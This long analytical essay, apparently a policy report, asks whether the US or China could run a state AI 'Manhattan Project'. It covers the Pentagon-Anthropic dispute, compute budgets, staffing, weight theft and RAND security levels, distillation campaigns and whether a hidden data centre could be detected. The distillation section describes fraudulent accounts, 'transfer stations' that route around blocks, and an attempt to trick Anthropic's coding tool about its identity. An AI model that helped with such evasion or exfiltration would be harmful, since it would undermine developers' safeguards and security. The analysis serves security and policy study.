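The Act also keeps expiring. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that it lapsed for part of October and November 2025. It was due to lapse again on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) August draft of this autumn's stopgap budget law included an extension. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the signed law funds the government until 11 December. If the Act was extended to the same date, Congress has only days left to renew it.

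### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government came close to testing the Act on an AI company in 2026. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), and Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until that Friday to accept his terms and threatened to invoke the Act otherwise.

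Rozenshtein thinks the legality of such an order would depend on what Hegseth demanded. If he wanted the existing model without the restrictions in Anthropic's contract, the government could argue that it was buying the same product on different terms, and the broad wording of the allocation power would help it. Anthropic could reply that it sells no such product to anyone. If Hegseth wanted the company to retrain Claude to remove restrictions built into the model, his case would be weaker, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the regulations normally let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply. Forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech, though this is unsettled. The nearest precedent Rozenshtein finds is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused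 to order this, but the FBI was relying on a much vaguer law.

In March Hegseth instead designated Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain. He did so under two laws, which is why two courts could reach opposite results. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), one designation rests on a defence procurement statute, and a federal court in San Francisco suspended it in March. The other rests on a law about the security of federal purchasing, and challenges to it go to the appeals court in Washington.

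In August the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, struck down the first designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with it. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive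 in three major cases since 2018.

Blacklisting an AI company is an odd choice for a government that might want to gather such companies together. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but its model weights and researchers stayed at the company, which now had a more distant relationship with the government. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth also contradicted himself by calling the company a danger to the supply chain while threatening to use a law meant for essential suppliers.

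Hegseth's threat may still have been useful. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by the time he made it. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein quotes, observes that a government can sometimes get its way by having a power without ever using it. A president might get a good deal of computing power this way. But Anthropic was fighting over the terms for two uses of one product. A company facing the loss of nearly all its chips would have much more reason to go to court, although judges might also defer more to a president in wartime.

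### What a Manhattan-sized budget would buy

At its peak the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 per cent of American output in a year. Berg and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI in July 2025, put the same share of today's economy at about $122 billion, and the Apollo moon programme's peak share of 0.8 per cent at $244 billion. The economy has grown a little since, so both figures should now be slightly higher. (The $30 billion that Katzke and Futerman give for the Manhattan Project adjusts the wartime bill for inflation, and leaves out how much bigger the American economy has become.)

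Berg and Ho work out what the Apollo-scale budget would buy if the government spent it each year for three years. They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Step | Running result |
|---|---|
| $244 billion a year for three years, with chips improving 30 per cent per dollar each year | Equivalent to $974 billion at first-year prices |
| 80 per cent of the money goes on hardware | $779 billion |
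| Each dollar buys 22 billion FLOP per second | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| The chips run for 100 days | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| They achieve 40 per cent of their top speed | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Less precise arithmetic doubles the speed | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The result is about 300 times the compute used to train Grok 3, the xAI model that Berg and Ho treat as the largest at the time. A Manhattan-scale budget would buy half as much. They say the Apollo-scale run would be about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, but their numbers give about 5,700. The larger ratio fits their overall estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for the end of 2027, which they give after a second calculation based on Nvidia's sales.

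These budgets looked enormous in 2025 but look less so now. The news agency Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had taken in $115.8 billion in a single quarter, nearly as much as the Manhattan-scale budget for a year. About 93 per cent came from data centres. At that rate, data-centre owners around the world are paying Nvidia about $430 billion a year, far more than even the Apollo-scale budget. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) described several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" as already under way, a comparison that now seems too modest on spending alone.

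Money is probably the smallest obstacle, but a government that spent $122 billion a year on chips and left the companies alone would be just one large customer among several, and its orders would raise the price for all of them. To get far ahead of the companies, it would need to use the chips they already have.

### One pile of chips

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) compiled data on large AI computing clusters up to March 2025. About 75 per cent of the clusters' combined performance was in the United States and 15 per cent in China, and companies owned about 80 per cent of that performance worldwide. These shares are rough, because the data cover perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity and are more than a year and a half old.

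No single company has most of the American chips. Berg and Ho estimate that merging them all would give the programme four or five times the compute of the largest existing project, which implies that the largest project has between a fifth and a quarter of the total. They think pooling, without any extra spending, would bring larger training runs forward by about a year. That gain is substantial but can be made only once, and the programme would then have to buy new chips to grow, as any other project would.

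Electricity limits what the programme could put in one place. Berg and Ho project that by the end of 2027 American chips will equal about 27 million H100s, the Nvidia chip they use as their unit of comparison. They calculate that running these on one site would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. This estimate relies heavily on newer chips being efficient. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 27 million actual H100s would need about 38 gigawatts, including cooling. Berg and Ho assume that chips become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year and run at 40 per cent utilisation. If that second assumption directly lowers their power estimate, it is optimistic, because a chip working well below its theoretical top speed can still draw most of its full power.

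They think the government could find 7.4 gigawatts of power. Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken around five years to build, but energy companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The generators would cost about $8 billion, a small sum compared with the cost of the chips. The government could instead enlarge a site already under construction. Companies were planning 3.4 gigawatts at Abilene in Texas and 4.5 at Homer City in Pennsylvania, and diverting enough existing power to bring either site up to 7.4 gigawatts would take only a few per cent of the state's generating capacity. Data centres can also be built quickly. xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, when even 16 months would normally be fast.

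Speed conflicts with security, however. Harris and Harris want a new site designed to be secure from the start. They warn that American data centres depend on Chinese-made components that could be secretly built for spying or sabotage, and that replacing those suppliers would take years. Their one-gigawatt site could power less than a seventh of Berg and Ho's pool of chips. A government could therefore have the largest pool soon, mostly in buildings that weren't designed to resist a foreign intelligence service, or a much smaller pool in a secure building later. It could also link many sites for one training run, which would ease the power problem but leave more buildings to guard.

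Even with the chips in place, the programme couldn't go straight to a training run hundreds of times larger than any before it. Researchers first do smaller runs to find out what breaks. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than expected.

Much of the burden would fall on the chips' other users. If the programme ran every American AI chip for 100 days, it would use 27 per cent of the country's AI computing that year, and during those 100 days hospitals, software companies and the Pentagon would have none. Customers' payments also help to finance the next generation of chips, so a programme that cut customers off would have to replace that money. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out price effects of this kind.

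A partial pool would do less damage. With half the American chips, the programme would still have about twice the compute of the largest existing project, and businesses could keep using the other half. This seems more likely than total pooling, at least in peacetime. A war would make it easier to win support in Congress for a national project, but if the war were over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, Nvidia might no longer be able to deliver the hardware.

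### Who could get a clearance

Harris and Harris write that "a large fraction" of the leading researchers in American AI laboratories are Chinese nationals, but they give no number, and the companies do not publish one. The nearest public count comes from MacroPolo, a think tank that traced researchers with papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Among roughly the top fifth of researchers, 38 per cent of those working at American institutions had a first degree from China and 37 per cent had one from the United States. The count is old, it includes universities, and a first degree is a poor guide to nationality, since some of the graduates from China will have become American citizens.

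Generally, only US citizens can hold an American security clearance. Agencies can give foreigners limited access to particular secrets, but do so sparingly. Citizens can be refused clearance too, and close relatives in China are a standard reason for concern. Harris and Harris say that Chinese intelligence also uses American citizens with family or money in mainland China, so a programme that took their advice would scrutinise naturalised researchers.

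A clearance requirement could severely shrink a small team. If the government wanted the best 400 researchers in the country, and they resembled MacroPolo's sample, about 150 would have taken their first degree in the United States and 250 abroad. If half of the 250 were citizens and half of those got a clearance, the programme would start with just over 210 people, even assuming that all 150 American graduates passed and agreed to come. These fractions are guesses, but more generous ones would still leave the programme well short of 400.

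Governments can waive their own security rules. In 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered a clearance for Robert Oppenheimer over the objections of security officers worried about his communist friends, and Oppenheimer proved an excellent laboratory director. But the project also admitted Klaus Fuchs, whom the British had vetted and who passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. An AI programme that waived the rules for its most gifted foreign researchers would take the same risk hundreds of times.

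Some AI researchers might not want to work at a secret site. They are used to changing employers, talking to friends at other companies and sometimes publishing their work, and they would lose most of that. Some would also object to building a weapon for any government. The president cannot conscript them, so they could resign, although they would still be bound by secrecy agreements. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a formal channel through which technical staff could dispute a safety decision anonymously, through a representative. Having a way to object might persuade some people to stay.

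Pay is an easier problem. The University of California employed the scientists at Los Alamos under a government contract, and a contractor today could keep paying researchers private salaries. If the government took enough of the chips, it would also draw researchers because its project would be the only place in the United States to work on the most capable models.

The programme might also need fewer people over time. Insiders told Harris and Harris that in February 2025 AI was writing up to half the code at their laboratories, and AI now writes most of it. If AI systems take over the research too, a small team of cleared staff could direct work that once needed hundreds of specialists, and chips would matter more than people. But if a government waited until then, the companies would already have done most of the remaining work.

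### Does the government need to own it?

Armies cannot fight without electricity, steel, explosives or computers, and the US government buys all of them from private companies. It keeps the last few steps of making weapons secret, so a foreign engineer can learn how jet engines work from a textbook and still be unable to build a B-2 bomber. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an essay written in reply to Aschenbrenner, uses this record to argue that AI will stay mostly private too. On this view, nuclear weapons are the exception, because governments controlled nearly the whole supply chain. A general AI model would be more like electricity than a bomb, because it would become a weapon only after somebody combined it with secret data, software and machinery, which the military already knows how to guard.

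The American record also has exceptions. The federal government ran the railways from December 1917 until March 1920, and the telephone and telegraph networks for about a year from the summer of 1918. Both were general technologies, and it returned both to private owners soon after the war.

A commenter on the essay replied that AI, unlike electricity, has a single difficult step that a government could control. Training the best models takes a huge cluster of chips and methods that relatively few researchers know. The commenter compared this step to enriching uranium for nuclear weapons. The comparison is fair for the most capable models but much weaker for older ones, which can run on far less hardware.

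If the difficult step is that narrow, the government would not need the whole industry. It could reserve the largest training runs for its own programme, control who may use the results, and let companies sell everything below that level. Hastings-Woodhouse's scheme for monopolising compute would have a similar effect. Partial control would cost the economy less than nationalisation, and the Defense Production Act fits it better. Its success would depend on where officials set the compute threshold. Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so a threshold that was safe one year might let a private company match the programme the next. If officials kept lowering the threshold, they would end up running most of the industry.

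### If Beijing tried it

China's government would face fewer legal obstacles. A 2017 law requires companies and citizens to support state intelligence work, the Communist Party has committees inside large private firms, and Chinese courts are unlikely to do what Judge Lin did. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, one of the country's biggest technology companies, two days before trading was due to start. If Beijing told its AI companies to merge their research, they could hardly refuse, though they could delay or cooperate halfheartedly.

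China could also find the money. Its output is a little under $20 trillion at market exchange rates, so a Manhattan-scale effort, at 0.4 per cent of output, would cost nearly $80 billion a year. The trillion-yuan plan that alarms Harris and Harris is spread over five years, at about $27 billion a year, which makes it a large industrial policy but well short of that scale.

China's difficulty is a shortage of chips. If it has 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power and the United States has 75, a Chinese programme that pooled every chip in the country would have roughly as much as the largest single American project has now. This estimate combines two rough sources, but the gap between the countries is wide enough that it would remain even if the figures were off by a good deal. China could power many more chips than it has, since it generates more than twice as much electricity as the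 United States. It is uncertain how far its own factories can close the gap under American export controls. For now, a programme that pooled all the chips in the United States would be far ahead of everyone else.

China would find staffing simpler in some ways. Its laboratories hire mostly Chinese citizens, so officials would have fewer foreigners to vet, and they could take away researchers' passports, which American employers cannot do. Nearly half of the top researchers in MacroPolo's sample took their first degree in China, but many now work abroad, where Beijing cannot order them into a laboratory.

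American vetting might send some foreign researchers home. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his clearance in 1950 because officials suspected he was a communist. The government held him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme.

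## Could the programme keep its work from spreading?

Qian Xuesen could take his knowledge of rockets to China without carrying documents, because he remembered it. Knowledge of AI can spread the same way when researchers change jobs or talk to outsiders. A spy can also copy the model weights, and a rival can train its own model on the leading model's answers (distillation). The rival may also make the same discovery independently.

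A closed state programme could stop nearly all distillation by keeping outsiders away from its models. It could make the weights much harder to steal if it accepted slower work and few users. It would have more trouble keeping ideas from spreading, and secrecy cannot stop a rival from discovering the same ideas independently.

### Stealing the weights

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, wrote the standard guide to this problem in 2024. They sorted attackers into five categories by the resources each could put into one operation, and defined a security level for each category. A developer reaches a level if its defences would probably stop attackers in that category.

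| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One person, a few weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading states' routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
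| SL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, reports that the RAND team found 38 distinct ways to attack model weights. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. A defender has to block every one of these attacks, because a thief needs only one to succeed.

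China would surely treat an American superintelligence programme as a top priority, so the programme would need SL5. Nevo and colleagues judged that AI companies could not reach that level soon, and could not reach it without help from national security agencies. Companies don't publish their levels, but in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights that the research organisation FAR.AI put online, the speaker guessed that most leading developers had nearly finished SL2 and were moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If that is right, these developers could resist a criminal gang but not a determined intelligence service.

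RAND recommends, among other defences, a physical limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A rough calculation shows why this suits a closed programme better than a company. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Suppose 5,000 staff each receive a million tokens of output a day (a token is a word fragment of about four bytes). Their output would total 20 gigabytes a day. If the limit were set at that amount, a thief who took over the whole connection would need 50 days to extract the weights.

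A public service has to send out far more. Figures in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) imply that OpenAI was handling about 20 trillion tokens a day for business customers and developers in late March. If a tenth of those were model output, the service was sending out eight terabytes of text a day, and a thief could hide the whole file in a few hours' traffic. A government that wanted this protection would therefore have to give up the mass market.

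Security also takes time. The newsletter post *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a task force trying to turn SL5 into a standard companies could adopt, while the companies' own security teams look for protection that won't slow development. Harris and Harris think most laboratory executives underestimate foreign spies. One former OpenAI researcher instead guessed that the executives know China has probably got in, expect a minor penalty at most from the government, and fear losing the race more. A state programme would have no American competitors, but its director would still be racing China and might also put speed ahead of security.

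Harris and Harris's insiders said that states regularly stole model weights, but no company or government appears to have publicly confirmed such a theft in 2025 or 2026. The best-known leaks are older and did not involve hackers. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted it on an internet forum. In January 2024, an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models.

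The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that the weights are safe, since a competent spy agency would use a stolen model quietly. It does suggest that Chinese companies haven't been selling stolen American models under their own names. If they could do that whenever they liked, their products would probably not be months behind American ones.

### What people carry in their heads

The thefts that have reached the courts mostly involve documents and know-how. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whose case Harris and Harris cite, copied files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. Prosecutors charged him in 2024 (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026), and a jury convicted him in January 2026. American companies also accuse one another of theft. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he took secrets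 about its Grok models when he accepted a job at OpenAI.

Aschenbrenner thinks stolen methods matter more in the near term than stolen weights. A training method that halves the compute needed for a given result is as useful as doubling the number of chips, and it remains useful after the model it came from is obsolete. It may also take only a few sentences to explain, so limiting outgoing data would not prevent its theft.

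The programme could vet its staff, monitor them and restrict what they may do after leaving. It could also divide the work so that few people understood all of it, as the Manhattan Project did, although Klaus Fuchs still learned enough to describe the bomb to the Soviet Union. Dividing the work slows research. An engineer trying to find out why a training run failed may need to know about the data, the chips and the algorithm, and would need separate permission to see each team's work.

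People outside the programme are a bigger difficulty. In the staffing example in the previous section, the programme wanted 400 researchers and could start with about 210. The other 190 would know most of the methods in use when the programme closed to outsiders, and they could take that knowledge to a company or another country. Their knowledge would go out of date, perhaps within a year or two at the current pace, so secrecy about ideas would protect the programme's later work much better than its starting position.

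### Training on the leader's answers

In distillation, developers train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers to their questions. The technique is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese developers are short of chips, and a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because it let them use one expensive query repeatedly.

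A separate Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found Chinese military researchers training defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026).

The American companies began to complain loudly in February 2026. According to Just Security, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini models.

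In September the US government made the accusation formal in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), which named those three firms along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that the six firms extracted billions of tokens, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of how they develop AI. They describe a grey market of "transfer stations", which are intermediaries that disguise where a request comes from, and software that switches to another route when an American company blocks one. MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

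China's embassy called the accusations a deliberate attack on the country's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation in July, when they met American officials in Chengdu. An American official told Reuters that they called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. The same official said the US government thinks distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, telling Reuters it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

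The agencies' evidence is uneven. They list a dozen American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may mean DeepSeek's later updates to both models, but DeepSeek could not have used GPT-5 to train the original R1, the version that startled investors.

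The agencies' case against Moonshot fits the dates better. They say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in early June 2026. Cloutier and colleagues were already praising Kimi K3 on 21 August. If the agencies are right, Moonshot collected Fable 5's answers and used them to produce a finished model in under eleven weeks.

The quantities are consistent with both views. If the 16 million exchanges with Claude averaged a thousand tokens, they came to 16 billion tokens, about 0.1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek says it used to train V3. Distillation on that scale can't replace the main training run or the chips it needs. But a small amount of good material can improve a model a lot late in training. DeepSeek greatly improved several smaller models with 800,000 examples that it prepared using R1, a twentieth of the number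 of exchanges with Claude.

A closed programme could stop distillation more easily than any other leak, because rivals can't train their own models on the answers of a model they can't query. But nobody else could use the model either, so the programme would lose the customers whose payments help to buy chips. The economic "offramp" that Harris and Harris want would make distillation possible again.

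Compromises include selling only weaker models or looking for suspicious accounts. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, argued in April that as detection improves, the abilities of distilled models may not hold up. The agencies also suggest secretly giving suspected distillers slightly altered answers. The Next Web objects that some of those suspects would be ordinary customers, who would have no way of knowing that their answers were worse.

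### How far behind are the followers?

Most recent measurements compare the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison also gives a rough idea of the gap between the United States and China.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has grown since only because no better open-weight model has appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

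The gap in cybersecurity looks larger. Barry compared models for Epoch AI in October 2026 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. Part of the difference from Raschka's figure may be timing, since Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

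Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. The estimates range from about two to seven months, depending on which skill is measured and when.

Cloutier and colleagues warn against judging models from different years by one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to a particular period. A rival's model can also match the leader's score without being able to do the same work. For example, Raschka estimates that DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release, but Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used it for economically valuable work.

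The largest omission is unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. If an American company uses a model internally for four months before selling it, a three-month public gap could actually be seven months. Chinese companies have private models too. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so even judging by public release dates, the company was closer to the leaders than its downloadable model was.

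All these figures are also limited as a guide to a state programme, because they describe followers who can read the leaders' papers, hire their former staff and query their models. Nobody has measured how far behind a rival would be if it could do none of that.

### Finding the same thing independently

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. This is the clearest recent sign of what such models can do. The companies had told the US government, and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newest US standards. They are withholding the methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both are hurrying to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of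 2027.

The weaknesses already exist in the underlying mathematics, so guarding the laboratory can't keep anyone else from finding them. The companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

This is good evidence that a discovery made with advanced AI may not stay exclusive for long. But the companies don't say whether they found the same weaknesses, or how many weeks apart. They also hire from the same small group of people and use similar methods and chips, so a Chinese laboratory might take much longer. On the other hand, the announcement helps rivals, who now know that the weaknesses exist and that an AI model can find them.

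Older examples from cryptography show how long secrets can last. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974 and kept them secret, but American academics found them independently in 1976 and 1977. IBM's secret lasted longer. By 1974 the company knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept quiet at the NSA's request. Outsiders did not publish it until around 1990.

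AI is probably closer to the GCHQ case, because thousands of people around the world are working on the same problems. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and hid both the model's training method and its raw reasoning. DeepSeek released a similar reasoning model, R1, 130 days later and published the method. The US agencies say DeepSeek had help from distillation, so R1 isn't a clean example of independent discovery. But OpenAI had shown everybody that the approach worked, so competitors knew what to pursue.

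### When secrecy pays

A government might still extend its lead by making its programme secret, if secrecy slowed the rival more than it slowed the programme. Suppose the programme is three months ahead and, working openly, would make 12 months' worth of progress in the next year. Secrecy slows it by a fifth, so it makes 9.6 months' worth. If the rival depends heavily on leaks and makes only seven months' worth without them, the lead grows to 5.6 months. If the rival can make 11 months' worth by itself, the lead shrinks to 1.6 months.

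The value of secrecy therefore depends on how much China relies on distillation. If Washington is right that distillation is the main reason China has kept up, closing the models could widen the gap considerably. If the two people who spoke to Reuters are right, secrecy would still slow the work and lose customers, but with much less benefit. The public evidence doesn't settle this, though the quantities of copied data suggest that Chinese developers would keep making substantial progress without distillation. Chinese researchers have also warned that relying too much on distillation leaves a developer dependent on other people's breakthroughs, and losing access might push Chinese developers to do more original work.

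Restricting access to the state programme alone would not preserve its lead. If American companies went on selling models a few months behind the programme's, rivals would distil those models, and the programme's lead over rivals would depend on its lead over the companies. The government would have to restrict the companies too, or keep their models far enough behind that copying them was of little use.

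Most of the leading Chinese models that outsiders know about are open-weight, so foreigners can download them. A Chinese programme would first have to end this practice. Beijing could order its companies to do so, but American intelligence agencies would be free to spy on those companies, though they are not allowed to spy on American AI companies.

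## Could the facility be hidden?

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the desert compound of an American superintelligence project would be "easily observed by satellite". They offer no measurements, but they are almost certainly right about a compound of the size they imagine. A government could hide a much smaller project, perhaps for years. It could also leave the buildings in plain view and conceal what its staff were doing in them, which would probably be a bigger problem for a rival.

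### What a million chips look like from outside

An H100 chip in a busy server uses about one kilowatt, including its share of the memory, fans and other parts around it. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, adds 60 per cent for cooling, which makes about 1.6 kilowatts. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put 100,000 H100s at about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts each. At that rate, a million chips would continuously draw 1.5 gigawatts, about a third of the output of Vogtle in Georgia, the biggest nuclear power station in the United States. With newer chips, the same amount of computing would take about one gigawatt. A million H100s would be a fairly modest state programme, only about 4 per cent of the American stock that Berg and Ho project for the end of 2027.

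That much electricity needs high-voltage lines and a large substation, or a power station on the site with its own fuel supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that a state might be able to generate substantial power covertly, because the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A million-chip site would need eight such reactors at 200 megawatts each.

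Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, which the operator has to remove before the chips fail. If a 1.5-gigawatt site did this entirely by evaporating water, it would lose more than 50,000 tonnes a day, or about 20 Olympic swimming pools. That much water would be hard to find in a desert. Dry cooling would avoid the need for it but cover a large area with fans. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* names cooling equipment as a key reason why people can find large data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes infrared cameras as particularly promising for finding concealed ones. Burying the servers would hide them from view, but the operator would still have to release their heat somewhere.

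Buying the chips leaves records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could identify many of the remaining owners, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But the records have gaps. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases account for about 300,000, so more than half may have escaped public notice. An American programme wouldn't need smugglers, but if it took chips from companies, those companies' customers would notice.

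Thousands of construction workers would also know that something large was going up, and location data from their phones could reveal the site. In January 2018 an Australian student picked out military bases in Syria and Afghanistan on a map of exercise routes that the fitness app Strava had published.

Researchers can reveal a secret project by going silent. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, which suggested that their work had become secret. Foreign intelligence officers would probably also notice if several hundred well-known AI researchers disappeared from conferences and professional networking sites. But the silence would be harder to interpret now, because the leading AI companies already keep much of their research secret.

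### What satellites have found

Epoch AI's *Methodology* says its trackers find possible data centre sites through news reports, satellite images and their own earlier research. They then study commercial satellite images, permits and company documents, and use models to estimate a site's power capacity, computing capacity and cost. From an image taken on 26 September 2025, they judged that two buildings at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, were probably fully operational. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A rival that checked the images every few months would have plenty of warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis, a private research firm, sells companies a model that also relies on satellite images.

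The public map of AI data centres is far from complete. Koopmanschap and Barten say the sites Epoch AI had identified held 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, though Epoch AI was looking only for large sites it could verify publicly. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites will be too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power.

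Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested satellite detection more directly in 2025 with a program that recognises data centres in images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample. It missed four, all between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four is a small number, but cooling equipment is a good explanation for the misses.

| Size of site | Power | Visible cooling equipment |
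|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on such a small building |

These results assume that the operator isn't trying to hide the facility. If it is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They don't estimate how likely such sites are. They write that what intelligence agencies could achieve by combining every method is "hard to estimate from public information". A million-chip site would be ten times the size of the largest in their range.

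### How the clues add up

Nobody appears to have published a measured estimate of how likely a spy agency is to find a secret AI site, so any calculation has to start with invented numbers. Suppose satellite images, chip records and informants each have a 40 per cent chance of exposing the site. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. The rival would then have about a 78 per cent chance of finding the site, compared with 40 per cent using any one method.

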